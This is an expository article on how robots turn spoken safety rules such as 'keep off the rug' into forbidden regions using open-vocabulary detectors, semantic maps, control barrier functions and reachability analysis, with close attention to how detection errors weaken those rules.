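# Robot safety rules stated in words and enforced through open-vocabulary perception

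## How a spoken rule becomes a region a robot must not enter

A robot safety rule stated in words restricts where a robot may go or how it may move, phrased the way one person would say it to another, such as "keep off the rug," "stay away from people," or "keep the water away from the laptop." Robots have had safety rules for decades, but engineers wrote them in advance as distances and speeds, and most were about avoiding collisions. With vision models that accept text, a user can instead name a thing to avoid. A detector finds it in the camera image, software marks the space it occupies as forbidden, and a controller keeps the robot out.

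An open-vocabulary detector finds the object named in the rule. It is a vision model that outlines whatever a text query names, without a category list fixed in training. Linking the word in the rule to particular pixels, and then to a place in the robot's surroundings, is called grounding. Every later step uses only the detector's outline, not the rug itself.

Not hitting a wall is a geometric constraint because it depends only on shape and position, and a sensor that measures distances is enough to enforce it. Staying off a rug is a semantic constraint because it depends on what the thing is or what it means to people. A wheeled robot can drive over a rug, and its distance readings give it no reason not to. In simulations in *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025), a robot whose filter only prevented collisions followed rules like "avoid rugs" and "avoid swimming pool" in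 25% of trials, presumably the ones where its route happened to lie elsewhere. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) removed that element of chance by placing the robot's goal so that the route led somewhere it should not go, such as past a line of traffic cones. A collision-only filter stopped none of those runs.

### From the sentence to a search term

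In the system Feng and colleagues built for a wheeled robot, a large language model (GPT-4o in their tests) turns a rule stated in words into a form with five fields: constraint type, object, buffer distance, maximum speed and maximum turning speed. For the rule "stay away from the rug", the form would read roughly "spatial exclusion, rug, 0.25 m", with the speed fields empty. "Move slowly on the carpet" would fill a speed field instead. For a vaguer rule, such as "be extra careful near stairs", the language model determines which fields apply.

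"Stay away" doesn't specify a distance, so the number has to come from the language model or from a further question to the user. Feng and colleagues prompt the model to generate a clarifying question when an instruction is ambiguous or conflicts with another. Over 60 parses, it produced a correct form 52 times and a clarifying question the other 8.

A person can read and correct such a form, but it discards nearly everything about the rug except its name. The speaker may have meant only the good rug in the living room, or the doormat and the fitted carpet as well. The form has no field for this distinction, so the detector receives only a noun. A category mismatch occurs when the detector returns a different set of objects from the one the speaker meant, and drawing sharper outlines does not fix it.

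Detector benchmarks tend to hide the ambiguity of short phrases. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) list several kinds in *SAM 3*: "mouse" can mean an animal or a device, "large" is a matter of opinion, and "mirror" may or may not include the frame. For their most careful test set, they collected three human annotations per phrase and scored each prediction against the one it matched best. This is fair to the detector because any reasonable reading earns full credit, but a robot's user has one reading in mind, and a detector can score well while marking a different region from the one the user meant.

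### How a text-queried detector decides

The detector compares a word with a picture by turning both into embeddings, lists of numbers in a shared space where related things lie close together. Minderer, Gritsenko and colleagues (2022) describe a simple way to build such a detector, OWL-ViT, in *Simple Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers*. They first trained an image encoder and a text encoder on 3.6 billion image–text pairs, so that pictures lie close to their own captions and far from mismatched ones. Then they added two small output heads that predict, for each image patch, a box and an embedding of its contents, and trained the whole model further on about 2 million images with labelled boxes.

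At run time the text encoder turns "rug" into a vector $t$, and the image encoder gives each patch $j$ a vector $e_j$. The model compares them by the angle between them,

$$\cos(e_j, t) = \frac{e_j \cdot t}{\|e_j\|\,\|t\|},$$

and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. OWLv2, the successor to OWL-ViT and a regular choice in robotics, works the same way at a larger scale. As *Vision-Language Model for Accurate Crater Detection* (2026) describes it, OWLv2 resizes each image to 960 by 960 pixels and produces 3,600 patch embeddings, each with its own box and a 512-number description of the contents. Its training drew on about 2 billion web images whose boxes came from OWL-ViT, so most of the examples it learned from were a predecessor's guesses and not human labels.

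The detector scores every patch for "rug", including patches of bare floor, and reports a box only if its score reaches a confidence threshold $\tau$. Users mostly leave $\tau$ at the default. *Zero-Shot 3D Plant Organ Segmentation with SAM3 and Semantic NeRFs* (2026), which compares two segmentation tools on photographs of begonias, ran one with the default thresholds of 0.35 for boxes and 0.25 for text, and the other with 0.5. Those defaults were not chosen with the harm of driving over a rug in mind. With a threshold of 0.35, a rug that scores 0.34 does not appear on the robot's map. Lowering the threshold would restore the rug, but would also add some patches of floor that resemble rugs.

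### Mixing the queries or keeping them apart

A robot with several rules may have to look for several kinds of object, and detectors handle multiple queries differently. In *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) classify detectors by the stage at which they combine text and image. Alignment-based detectors such as OWLv2 encode the image and each query separately, then compare them only at the end. The score for "rug" is therefore the same whether or not the robot is also looking for "cable". Minderer and colleagues also defend this design for its speed, because the text embeddings do not depend on the image and thousands of queries can be run on a single image.

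Fusion-based detectors mix text and image before they score anything. The best-known is Grounding DINO, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding DINO*, designed on the view that earlier and repeated mixing gives a better match between words and regions. Their model joins all the category names into one line of text, and the text then acts on the image at three points. First, layers of cross-attention let image features and word features modify each other. Next, the model picks the parts of the image worth examining. It computes the dot product of every image feature with every word feature, takes the best word match for each image location, and keeps the top 900 locations out of more than 10,000:

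$$\mathbf{I}_{900} = \mathrm{Top}_{900}\left(\max_{\text{words}}\; \mathbf{X}_I \mathbf{X}_T^{\top}\right).$$

Finally, a decoder consults both the text and the image again while it refines the boxes.

One rule can interfere with another at the middle step, because all the names in the query share the 900 places. A faint rug can rank lower when the query also lists chairs and cables and the room is full of them. Liu and colleagues anticipated some interference, so they block attention between unrelated category names inside the text encoder to keep "rug" from affecting the representation of "cable". This block applies only to the text, and the whole list still affects the image features. Kim and colleagues found that, in the three fusion-based detectors they tested, detections of the same person can change with the other names in the query.

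These models produce raw scores for word fragments, not categories, so phrases of several words need one more step. According to *SL-Ground* (2026), the detector calculates a category's score by taking either the average or the highest of its fragments' scores. If a rule mentions "caution tape" and the detector takes the highest, a strong match to "tape" alone can give the whole phrase a high score, and the robot may treat a roll of parcel tape as a hazard.

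Meta released SAM 3 in November 2025. It is a segmenter, so it returns a mask (the exact set of pixels an object covers) and not only a box. Carion and colleagues designed it to take one short noun phrase at a time and return a mask for every matching object. It mixes the phrase with the image features early, as Grounding DINO does, but because each query holds a single phrase, a rule about cables cannot affect the result for rugs. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) points out that every phrase is a separate query against the image, so processing time grows with the list of rules.

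SAM 3 also splits the scoring in two. One number, the presence score $p$, estimates whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. Another, $m_i$, estimates how well candidate $i$ matches, supposing that it does. The final score is the product

$$s_i = m_i \, p,$$

and the usual cut-off is 0.5. A candidate with a match score of 0.9 and a presence score of 0.5 comes out at 0.45 and disappears. If $p$ falls below 0.5, no candidate can survive, however good its match. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, showed that this happens in practice even where another branch of the same network still outlines the region, and that phrasing can bring it on: SAM 3 accepted "glass" on 93% of one set of test images and "see-through object" on 1%.

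On SA-Co/Gold, a benchmark built around such phrases, SAM 3 scores 54.1, compared with an estimated 72.8 for people and 24.6 for the best earlier detector in that comparison, a version of OWLv2. The score combines mask quality with how reliably the system detects whether the object is present. In the begonia photographs, SAM 3 overlapped the true plant parts far better than Grounded-SAM, a pipeline that starts from Grounding DINO's boxes (0.84 against 0.60). But in the example image, SAM 3's remaining errors were all missed regions, while Grounded-SAM confused stems with leaves. This is only one plant, but a model with a higher average score can still miss part of a region the robot must not enter, which is the error that breaks a keep-out rule.

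Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026) is a drop-in replacement for SAM 3 that doubles video speed, from 16 to 32 frames per second, when the scene holds a moderate number of objects. Wu and colleagues found that its pattern of accepted and rejected phrases hardly differs from SAM 3's. *Falcon Perception* (Falcon Vision Team, 2026) describes a single network that mixes text and image from the first layer and reports a mask score of 68.0 on the SA-Co benchmark, against 62.3 for SAM 3. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (Gabeur, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an image generator trained to paint the requested category in a given colour. This model beats SAM 3 on street scenes (69.9 against 65.2). With a language model's help, it reaches 47.5 on SA-Co/Gold, below SAM 3, which was trained on that benchmark's training data. In the street-scene test, each pixel takes the category with the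 nearest colour, so a safety system has no confidence score to adjust.

### From pixels to a failure set

A mask says which pixels show the rug. To find out where the rug is, the robot needs the distance to each of those pixels, which a depth camera supplies. For a pixel $u$ columns to the right of the image centre, at depth $Z$, with a camera of focal length $f$ measured in pixels, the sideways position is

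$$X = \frac{uZ}{f}.$$

With $f = 600$, a rug edge 120 pixels right of centre and 3 m away lies 0.6 m to the right. The robot then uses its estimated position and heading to place that point on a map of the room. If the heading estimate is off by two degrees, a point 3 m away is misplaced by about 10 cm.

Feng and colleagues merge the points from successive frames into a three-dimensional grid, so that the rug stays on the map after the camera turns away. They then flatten the grid into a floor plan of occupied and free cells. None of these steps involves recognition, and *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* likewise uses only geometry after the mask. If the detector outlines a beige floor tile instead of the rug, these steps will map the tile just as accurately. Detectors that return boxes also add area to the region, since a box around a circular rug covers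 27% more of the image than the rug does.

The marked cells, plus the buffer, give the failure set: the set of robot states that a constraint forbids. Let $d(x)$ be the distance from robot position $x$ to the nearest marked cell, counted as negative inside the marked area, and let $b$ be the buffer. Then

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{rug}} = \{\,x : d(x) - b \le 0\,\}.$$

When several rules are in force, the robot must avoid the union of their failure sets, along with the ordinary obstacles in its collision map. Adding a rule can enlarge this forbidden region but never shrink it, so a new rule cannot restore floor that a bad mask wrongly excluded.

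### What the filter guarantees

The last component is the safety filter, which checks each proposed action and changes it as little as possible to keep the robot out of the failure set. The planner that proposes the actions can be anything, including one with no safety provisions at all. Ravichandran and colleagues build their filter on a control barrier function (CBF), a function $h(x)$ that is non-negative in safe states, with a condition on its rate of change that keeps the robot in them. They use signed distance to the edge of the safe region. For a robot whose state changes as $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$ under the command $u$, the condition is

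$$\nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The left side is the rate at which the safety margin changes. The condition lets the margin shrink quickly while it is large and forbids any shrinking once it reaches zero. Among all the commands that satisfy it, the filter picks the one closest to what the planner wanted.

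One dimension is enough to see this at work. A robot drives straight at the rug at speed $v$, and $h$ is the distance in metres to the estimated boundary. The margin shrinks at the rate $v$, so the condition becomes $-v \ge -\alpha h$, with $\alpha$ now a plain number, or

$$v \le \alpha h.$$

Ravichandran and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.25, which this example takes as per second. The robot may then approach the boundary at up to 0.5 m/s from two metres away and 0.25 m/s from one metre. If the planner commands a steady 0.4 m/s toward the boundary, the filter leaves that speed unchanged until the robot is 1.6 m away, then slows it down. Even if the robot always moves at the maximum allowed speed, the distance decays as $h(t) = h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which approaches zero but never crosses it.

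Suppose the detected outline falls 0.2 m short of the rug's real edge. The filter computes $h$ from the outline, so when the robot's front reaches the real edge, $h$ is still 0.2 m and the filter permits a speed of 0.05 m/s. The robot may therefore stop with its front 0.2 m inside the rug. The filter has still worked correctly, because $h$ never went negative. The mathematics guarantees only that the robot stays outside the estimated boundary.

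A buffer of 0.25 m would have covered this error with 5 cm to spare, but it would also have kept the robot off a strip of floor that wide around every rug. A different filter would not have helped. Feng and colleagues simulate batches of command sequences a short way ahead and judge each by the smallest margin it reaches, but those margins are also distances to the detected region.

### Four errors and what each does to the failure set

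If the detector misses the rug, the failure set doesn't include it. The distance $h$ is then measured only to whatever else is in the set. It stays well above zero, so the filter passes the planner's commands through unchanged, and the robot's records look the same as they would if the room had no rug.

Over-inclusive detection, where the detector marks more of the scene than the rule covers, adds free floor to the failure set. For example, a robot 0.5 m wide can fit through a 0.8 m gap between a rug and a wall. If the mask extends 0.35 m past the rug's edge, only 0.45 m remains, and the robot can't pass. It obeys the rule but doesn't complete its task. Feng and colleagues count such runs as timeouts due to perception, and they list freezing behind an object whose mask is too large among their system's limitations.

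A region can also be the right size but in the wrong place. If the outline of a rug is off by 0.3 m, a strip of rug is unprotected on one side and an equal strip of bare floor is off limits on the other. A misplaced detection can therefore let the robot break the rule and also obstruct it in the same run. Drift in the robot's estimate of its own position and bad depth readings both cause this kind of shift. Ravichandran and colleagues also saw depth noise create nonexistent obstacles that blocked the way through.

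When detection is late, the correct region enters the failure set only after the robot has reached it. Part of the delay is computing time. Ravichandran and colleagues decide what is hazardous with a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. It needs about 4 seconds per answer, and a robot moving at 0.5 m/s covers 2 m in that time. Their map adds further delay, because a cell counts as safe as long as at least half of the points recorded in it were labeled safe. If 40 early points in a cell mislabeled the rug as floor, the cell stays safe until 41 later points are labeled unsafe.

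The CBF guarantee doesn't cover this case, because Ravichandran and colleagues assume that a map update never turns the robot's current position from safe to unsafe. If an update does, $h$ jumps below zero and standing still no longer satisfies the condition. With $h = -0.3$ m, the one-dimensional rule requires $v \le -0.075$ m/s, so the robot, which has already been on the rug for a while, has to back out.

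Category mismatch causes some of the errors on this list, because the speaker and the detector may apply the same word to different objects. If a speaker means "rug" to include the doormat and the detector leaves it out, the result is a missed detection. If the detector includes a fitted carpet that the speaker didn't mean, the detection is over-inclusive. In both cases the detector's classification may be correct by any dictionary.

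### Why a missed chair is not a missed rug

The effect of a missed detection depends on what else the robot can sense. Suppose the rule is "stay away from the chair" and the detector misses the chair. The robot that Feng and colleagues used also carries a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances in a horizontal plane, and it builds its collision map from these measurements without identifying the obstacles. The chair's legs cross the plane, so the chair is still in the geometric failure set. The robot loses the extra margin the user asked for and may pass too close, but it does not run into the chair.

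Rugs and spills lie below the scan. Tilting a depth camera down at them helps little, because their surfaces are about as flat and drivable as the floor around them. Only the detector can put them into the failure set, and if it fails, no other sensor can compensate.

Many rules forbid a robot from entering the empty space under or above an object. Feng and colleagues told a robot in a cluttered office not to go under a standing desk. Collision sensing detects a desk's legs but treats the space between them as open, and when the robot relied on it alone, it tried to take a shortcut underneath. Similarly, ordinary obstacle avoidance keeps a robot arm from touching a laptop with a cup of water but allows it to hold the cup directly above the keyboard.

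## VLMaps: obstacle maps built from a list of words

Collision sensing can also rule out space that a particular robot could safely use. A depth camera measures a table the same way for a wheeled robot, which has to drive around it, and a drone, which can fly over it. *CapNav* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used hand labels to record which routes five kinds of agent could take through 45 scanned indoor scenes. An adult with no motor disabilities could complete all 473 tasks, a four-legged robot 97% of them, a sweeping robot 57%, a wheelchair user 48% and a humanoid robot 22%.

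VLMaps, a mapping system from 2022, lets different robots share one map of a building. Each robot gets its own list, in ordinary words, of things that count as obstacles.

### Labelling the map

Huang, Mees and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Language Maps for Robot Navigation*, start from a video with depth readings that the robot records while exploring. They don't use a detector that returns boxes. Their vision model, LSeg, computes an embedding for every pixel, in the same space as the text embeddings of CLIP, a widely used image–text model. The depth reading places each pixel in the room, and the software then drops it straight down onto a grid of floor cells. Many pixels land in the same cell, from different heights and different frames, and the cell stores the average of their embeddings $q_1, \dots, q_n$:

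$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} q_m.$$

Words come in only when someone queries the map. The user supplies a list such as "chair", "sofa", "table", "other", CLIP turns each word $l$ into a vector $e_l$, and each cell takes the word that matches best:

$$\text{label}_{ij} = \arg\max_{l}\; M_{ij}\cdot e_l.$$

This step has no confidence threshold, so every cell gets a word from the list, however poor the match. A cell's label can change when the user adds or deletes some other word.

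### From labels to obstacles

The obstacle map begins with depth alone. A cell of the base map $O$ is 1 if at least one measured point above it lies between a lower height $t_1$ and an upper height $t_2$, and 0 otherwise. The two limits keep the floor and the ceiling from counting as obstacles. The software then labels the cells from a list of candidate words, which gives a mask $S_l$ for each word. For robot $k$, the user picks the subset $L_k$ of words that this robot cannot pass. The robot's obstacle map is the union of those masks, intersected with the base map:

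$$O^{(k)} = O \,\cap \bigcup_{l \in L_k} S_l.$$

Huang and colleagues give the example of a large mobile robot whose list contains "table" and a drone whose list does not. The two lists produce two obstacle maps from the same stored data, without a second scan. In their simulator tests the choice was more elaborate, because the software also needs words for the things a robot may pass:

| Robot | Words kept as obstacles | Words left open |
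|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | wall, chair, table, window, stairs, other | floor, wall above the door |
| Drone | wall, window, stairs, ceiling lights, cabinet, other | chair, sofa, table, counter, counter support, floor |

The odd entry "wall above the door" is presumably there because a top-down map projects that piece of wall onto the doorway's cells, which would mark the doorway as blocked. Some differences between robots can't be expressed as a list of categories. Unlike stairs, a corridor too narrow for a humanoid isn't a category, so the planner has to identify it from the robot's dimensions.

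### What the navigation tests measured

Most of the experiments tested how well a robot could find things using the labels. In simulated homes, the robot had to visit four kinds of object in turn and stop within a metre of each. With VLMaps it reached 59% of the 364 targets, compared with 36% for the best earlier method tested, and it reached all four in a row in 15% of runs. With a map that carried the true labels, it reached 85% of targets and all four in 67% of runs, so wrong labels account for most of the failures. The robot had more trouble with instructions such as "east of the table", following four in a row in 10% of runs, or 29% with true labels. A real robot reached 10 of 20 goals, and Huang and colleagues attributed the failures to inaccurate depth readings and imprecise movement.

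A separate test of the obstacle lists used more than 100 sequences of goals in simulated rooms. It measured success weighted by path length (SPL), which multiplies each success by the length of the shortest possible route divided by the length of the actual route, so detours lower the score.

| Setup | All targets reached | First target reached | SPL, first target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot with its own map | 52.3% | 53% | 49.0% |
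| Drone with the wheeled robot's map | 53.3% | 53% | 41.8% |
| Drone with its own map | 55.0% | 56% | 45.4% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the drone flies more efficiently with its own map, and in one example it goes straight over a sofa that the wheeled robot has to drive around. But the average efficiency of successful runs, calculated by dividing SPL by the success rate, rises only from 0.79 to 0.81. Most of the drone's gain in SPL on the first target comes from reaching it more often. Neither measure includes collisions, so these results don't show how often a map left out something solid.

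### When an object is not on the list

Read literally, the formula opens every cell whose word is not in $L_k$, even if the depth camera recorded a solid object there. This is an inference from the formula, not a result that Huang and colleagues report. Their word lists limit the effect, because both robots keep "other" as an obstacle. The cells of an object that nobody thought to name therefore stay closed unless a word outside $L_k$ is the best match.

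For the wheeled robot, that would take something that resembles floor, perhaps a low wooden crate on a wooden floor. The drone has six excluded words, so it can go wrong in more ways. A person sitting in a chair is not on its list, and if "chair" is the best match for the cells the person occupies, the drone may fly over the person.

The label "other" may not catch much, because LSeg tends to encode unfamiliar things much like familiar ones. When Huang and colleagues labelled simulated homes with a standard set of categories, the areas labelled "seating" had no overlap with the real seating. They explain that the model encodes such objects as something like "chair" or "sofa", and the drone's obstacle map treats areas with either label as free space.

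A wrong label changes the obstacle map only if it moves an object from the kept words to the excluded ones. A cabinet labelled "wall" is still an obstacle for the drone, but a cabinet labelled "counter" disappears from the map. In the same test, the overlap between labelled and true areas, as a share of their combined area, was 98.6% for walls and 77.0% for chairs, but 22.0% for stairs and 1.9% for cabinets, both of which the drone has to avoid. These figures are not error rates for the drone's obstacle map, because the drone test used different scenes and word lists.

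Naming everything in advance is not an easy fix. *Hierarchical Open-Vocabulary 3D Scene Graphs for Language-Grounded Robot Navigation* (Werby, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested VLMaps with 1,624 categories to choose from, and VLMaps ranked the right one in its top 500 for only 40% of objects.

A labelling error is more serious for a robot using VLMaps than for one with a separate lidar collision map, because VLMaps keeps a measured obstacle on the map only if its label matches a word on the list. A chair with the wrong label can therefore disappear from the map.

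### When a rug is on the list

Adding "rug" to the list doesn't keep the robot off the rug. A rug lies below $t_1$, so its cells are 0 in the base map $O$ and stay 0 after the intersection, whatever the mask shows. This too is an inference, but it follows directly from the formula. Because $O^{(k)}$ is always a subset of $O$, no list of words can mark a cell as an obstacle if the depth measurements left it free. Huang and colleagues added the intersection to discard false obstacle labels on the floor, but it can't distinguish those from a correct label on a rug, so it discards both.

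Werby and colleagues, some of whom also worked on VLMaps, build their own system's obstacle map from points between 0.2 and 1.5 m above the floor. That map would omit a rug, a spill, a power cable and even a 15 cm step. Lowering the 0.2 m limit to 5 mm might catch a thick rug, but it would also mark bare floor as an obstacle wherever the depth camera overestimates the floor's height by 5 mm.

### The later version

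*Multimodal Spatial Language Maps for Robot Navigation and Manipulation* (Huang, Mees and colleagues, 2024) keeps this procedure for the flat map and adds a three-dimensional map, in which each small cube of occupied space has its own embedding. The user now lists both free concepts, such as "floor", and obstacle concepts, such as "chair", "table" and "other". The software labels each cube with the best-matching word, then projects the obstacle cubes down onto a floor plan and leaves everything else open.

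The description of this step includes neither a height band nor an intersection, which changes both inferences. If the user lists "rug" as an obstacle, the cubes at floor level can close those cells, as long as the labels distinguish rug from floor. An unlisted object's cells open only if a free concept matches the object better than every obstacle concept, including "other". But a false "rug" label on bare floor now closes it, because nothing is left to filter out such errors.

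The later version also accepts a sound as an obstacle. A user could forbid the area around "the sound of glass breaking", which might help when no object marks the danger. But the map ties each sound to the place where the robot heard it, not to its source. If a glass broke in the kitchen while the robot was in the hall, the map would mark part of the hall as an obstacle.

Both versions rely on a map made before the robot sets out. People who walk through during the recording leave trails of points, and a chair that someone moves afterwards stays in its old place on the map. A rule like "stay away from people" needs current detections.

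### A robot that uses words only for its target

*OK-Robot* (Liu, Orru and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that fetches household objects on request. For navigation, the robot uses an object's name only to find the best-matching point in an iPhone scan of the room. It does not use words to build its obstacle map.

The obstacle map comes from the same scan but uses only heights. The software marks a 10 cm cell as blocked if anything occupies the space between floor and ceiling height. It also blocks everything within 20 cm of an occupied point, and any cell where the scan captured neither floor nor ceiling, which it treats as unexplored.

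In ten cluttered homes, the robot completed 58.5% of its tasks. The most common cause of failure, at 9.3%, was the search returning the wrong object. A small change in wording could affect the result, as when "grey eye glass box" failed but "grey eyeglass box" worked. An error like this sends the robot to the wrong place, but it can't make the robot plan a path through a table.

Under the same design, no instruction can let the robot through a curtain or keep it off a rug. Liu and colleagues mention that the robot's small wheels sometimes had trouble moving between carpet and bare floor, yet the obstacle map marks both as open.

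### Words that remove obstacles and words that add them

The effect of a recognition error depends on whether a word names something the robot may pass through or something it must avoid. If a user says the robot may go through the curtain and the detector misses the curtain, the robot is stuck. If the detector mistakes a wall for a curtain, the robot may drive into the wall. With a keep-out rule, a missed detection may let the robot enter a forbidden area, while a false detection may block its way.

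VLMaps takes a list of obstacles, and its original formula can only remove obstacles from the map, not add them. A measured obstacle disappears unless a word on the list matches it. *Interactive Navigation in Environments with Traversable Obstacles* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) instead keeps obstacles by default for a four-legged robot. A language model reads an instruction such as "go through the curtain and watch out for the chair" and marks the curtain as passable and the chair as not. Grounding DINO draws boxes around both in the camera image. The software clears the lidar points inside the curtain's box, except where the chair's box overlaps it, and still treats everything outside the boxes as impassable. The robot walked through four kinds of curtain and through artificial grass.

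The scheme still has a gap, because a box around a curtain also contains whatever stands in front of it. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, a person the instruction didn't mention has no box of their own, so the software would clear their lidar points along with the curtain's. The system also doesn't check whether the user is right. In one simulation, the robot was told to go through an orange wooden wall, which the team assumed to be passable for the test. The software cleared part of the wall and planned a path through it.

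*NavPatch* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses words both to add obstacles to a measured map and to remove them. Every five seconds, a vision-language model proposes changes based on the current scene, such as adding a floor cable, removing a curtain or extending the forbidden area around a traffic cone. Where an addition and a removal overlap, the addition takes precedence. Removals apply only to obstacles from live sensing, so they cannot delete a wall in the stored map.

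In 43 of 50 real runs, the robot reached its goal without a collision. The changes were much less reliable. Of the changes the system made, 40.7% did not match an object that needed that change in that place, and 24.9% of the visible objects that needed a change never got the right one. Sun and colleagues explain that many of these errors were away from the robot's route, so the success rate depends partly on where the errors fell. They counted 42 missed changes. Ten were removals, and missing one at worst leaves a passage blocked. The other 32 were additions and extensions, and missing one leaves space open that the robot should have avoided.

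Each change also expires after 20 seconds unless a new detection renews it. When a removal expires, the curtain becomes an obstacle again, and the robot waits or goes around it. When an addition expires, the cable disappears from the map even though it is still on the floor.

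## Telling a mobile robot to avoid a rug, caution tape or a desk

To keep a robot off a rug, the software has to block off floor that the depth camera measured as free. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this while the robot is driving. When a person says "Don't drive over the rug", the system sends the words and the current camera image to OWLv2. It then projects the boxes that OWLv2 returns onto the floor and adds them to the walls and furniture already on the map. Feng and colleagues later replaced the boxes with masks and extended the approach to rules about speed and distance. They also tested the box method alongside their own, which gives a fairly direct measure of how much worse a loose outline performs.

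### From boxes to forbidden floor

The robot starts with a failure set $\hat{\mathcal{F}}^0$ from an ordinary mapping run, which contains only physical obstacles. At each later step $t$, OWLv2 receives the image $o^t$ and all the commands so far, $\ell^{0:t}$, and returns a set of boxes $\phi(o^t, \ell^{0:t})$. The new failure set is

$$\hat{\mathcal{F}}^{t+1} = \hat{\mathcal{F}}^{t} \cup \mathrm{proj}\big(\phi(o^t, \ell^{0:t})\big),$$

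where $\mathrm{proj}$ uses the depth readings to place the contents of the boxes on the floor plan. The hat marks this as the robot's estimate. The region the person has in mind is $\mathcal{F}^*$.

A union can close floor that depth measurements left open, which VLMaps could not do. A rug that OWLv2 misses in one frame can also still enter the set from the next. But the formula never removes area, so a false box from a single frame would stay for the rest of the run. If each frame had an independent 2% chance of producing a false box, a run of 100 frames would have an 87% chance of picking up at least one.

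Boxes also contain background. The software places each pixel at its measured depth, so floor visible inside a barbell's box becomes forbidden even when it is well behind the barbell. Santos and colleagues call the box an over-approximation and recommend segmentation for future work. For now, they ignore any pixel beyond a set distance from the robot.

A short cutoff excludes more background but leaves less time to react. With a 2 m cutoff, for example, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s would reach the rug 4 seconds after the rug's near edge entered the failure set. At 1 m/s, it would reach the rug in 2 seconds.

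### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Whether a robot can avoid a rug depends on its heading as well as its distance from the edge. At 10 cm away, a robot driving alongside the rug can carry on, but one facing the rug may already be unable to turn in time. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes, for every position and heading, whether the robot can still stay out of the failure set, which here is the set of positions on the rug.

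It needs a model of how the robot moves. Santos and colleagues use position $(p_x, p_y)$ and heading $\theta$, with speed $v$ and turning rate $\omega$ as the commands:

$$\dot{p}_x = v\cos\theta + d_x, \qquad \dot{p}_y = v\sin\theta + d_y, \qquad \dot{\theta} = \omega.$$

The terms $d_x$ and $d_y$ are disturbances of up to 0.1 m/s that represent effects the model leaves out, such as wheel slip. In simulation, the robot moves at 0.1 to 1 m/s and turns at up to 1 radian (57 degrees) per second. It cannot stop or reverse, so it can avoid a rug only by steering.

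Let $g(s)$ be a function of the robot's state $s$ that is zero or negative inside the failure set and positive outside, such as the distance to its edge. The method assigns each state a value, which in simplified notation is

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\,\min_{d}\,\min_{t \ge 0}\; g(s(t)).$$

The value $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the robot will ever have, starting from state $s$, if it steers as well as possible under the worst possible disturbance. If $V(s)$ is zero or negative, the robot cannot be sure of staying out of the failure set. These states form the backward reachable tube, which contains the failure set itself and a fringe of states from which even the best steering may not prevent failure.

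The width of the fringe depends on the robot's heading. A point-sized robot facing the edge of a wide rug can best avoid it by slowing to 0.1 m/s and turning as sharply as possible. This takes it around a circle of radius 0.1 m, so it needs 10 cm of clear floor, or about 26 cm if the disturbance pushes it toward the rug the whole time. A robot driving parallel to the edge needs less than 1 cm.

Software finds $V$ by working backward in time from $V = g$ until the values settle. At every state it enforces

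$$\min\Big\{\, D_\tau V + \max_a \min_d \nabla V \cdot f(s,a,d),\;\; g(s) - V \,\Big\} = 0,$$

where $f$ is the motion model and $D_\tau V$ is the rate at which the value changes with time. One of the two terms has to be zero. If $g - V$ is zero, the robot's worst moment is now. Otherwise the worst moment lies ahead, and the motion model determines the value. The same calculation yields a safe action for each state, namely the command that raises $V$ fastest against the worst disturbance.

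The filter passes the planner's command through while $V$ is positive and substitutes the safe action once $V$ reaches zero. Santos and colleagues switch slightly earlier, at a small positive value, to allow for delays in the network and the motors.

Every new box changes $g$, and therefore $V$. To save time, the software uses warm starting, which means it begins the new calculation from the previous values of $V$ instead of from $g$. A rug in one corner affects few states elsewhere in the room, so most of the old values are still right. The detector and the reachability update run in parallel with the controller, and the robot keeps using the old values as it drives until the new ones are ready.

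### "Floormat and weights" or "exercise station"

Santos and colleagues tested how the phrasing of a rule affects the region. They used two simulated rooms. One was a living room with a floor mat and barbells in a corner, and the other a hallway with an expensive rug. For the gym corner they tried "Avoid the…" with four endings: "floormat and weights", "free weights area", "workout room" and "exercise station". For each phrase they divided the area of the estimated region by that of the true one:

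$$\text{area ratio} = \frac{|\hat{\mathcal{F}}|}{|\mathcal{F}^*|}.$$

The phrase "floormat and weights" gave a ratio of 0.83, so the forbidden region was a little too small. "Exercise station" gave 4.04, and the forbidden region covered most of the room. In the hallway, the ratio stayed close to 1 for all four phrases: "carpet", "expensive rug", "rug" and "rug in the hallway".

The difference is probably that "rug" names one object with a clear edge, while "exercise station" names a use of space, which could mean a mat and some weights, the whole corner, or the room. The person meant the mat and weights, but OWLv2 returned something larger that also fit the words.

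The researchers also measured overlap, using intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the combined area:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|\hat{\mathcal{F}} \cap \mathcal{F}^*|}{|\hat{\mathcal{F}} \cup \mathcal{F}^*|}.$$

A perfect match scores 1. A region 4.04 times as large as the true one cannot score above 0.25, even if it covers the whole true region. But the scores were fairly low in both rooms, including the hallway, where the area was about right. Santos and colleagues attribute this to the distance cutoff, which leaves out the far parts of the mat or rug. They add that this had little effect on the robot's behaviour, which depends mostly on what the detector finds nearby.

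The cutoff cannot fully explain the low overlap in the hallway. If it had only trimmed the far end of the rug, the area ratio would also have dropped below 1. A ratio near 1 with low overlap means the region also included bare floor, about as much as the rug it left out. For example, with a ratio of 1 and an IoU of 0.5, a third of the rug is unprotected and an equal area of floor is closed to the robot. The extra floor may come from the corners of the boxes. A rug seen at an angle looks like a trapezoid, and an upright box around it includes a triangle of floor on either side.

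### Planning around the region or filtering against it

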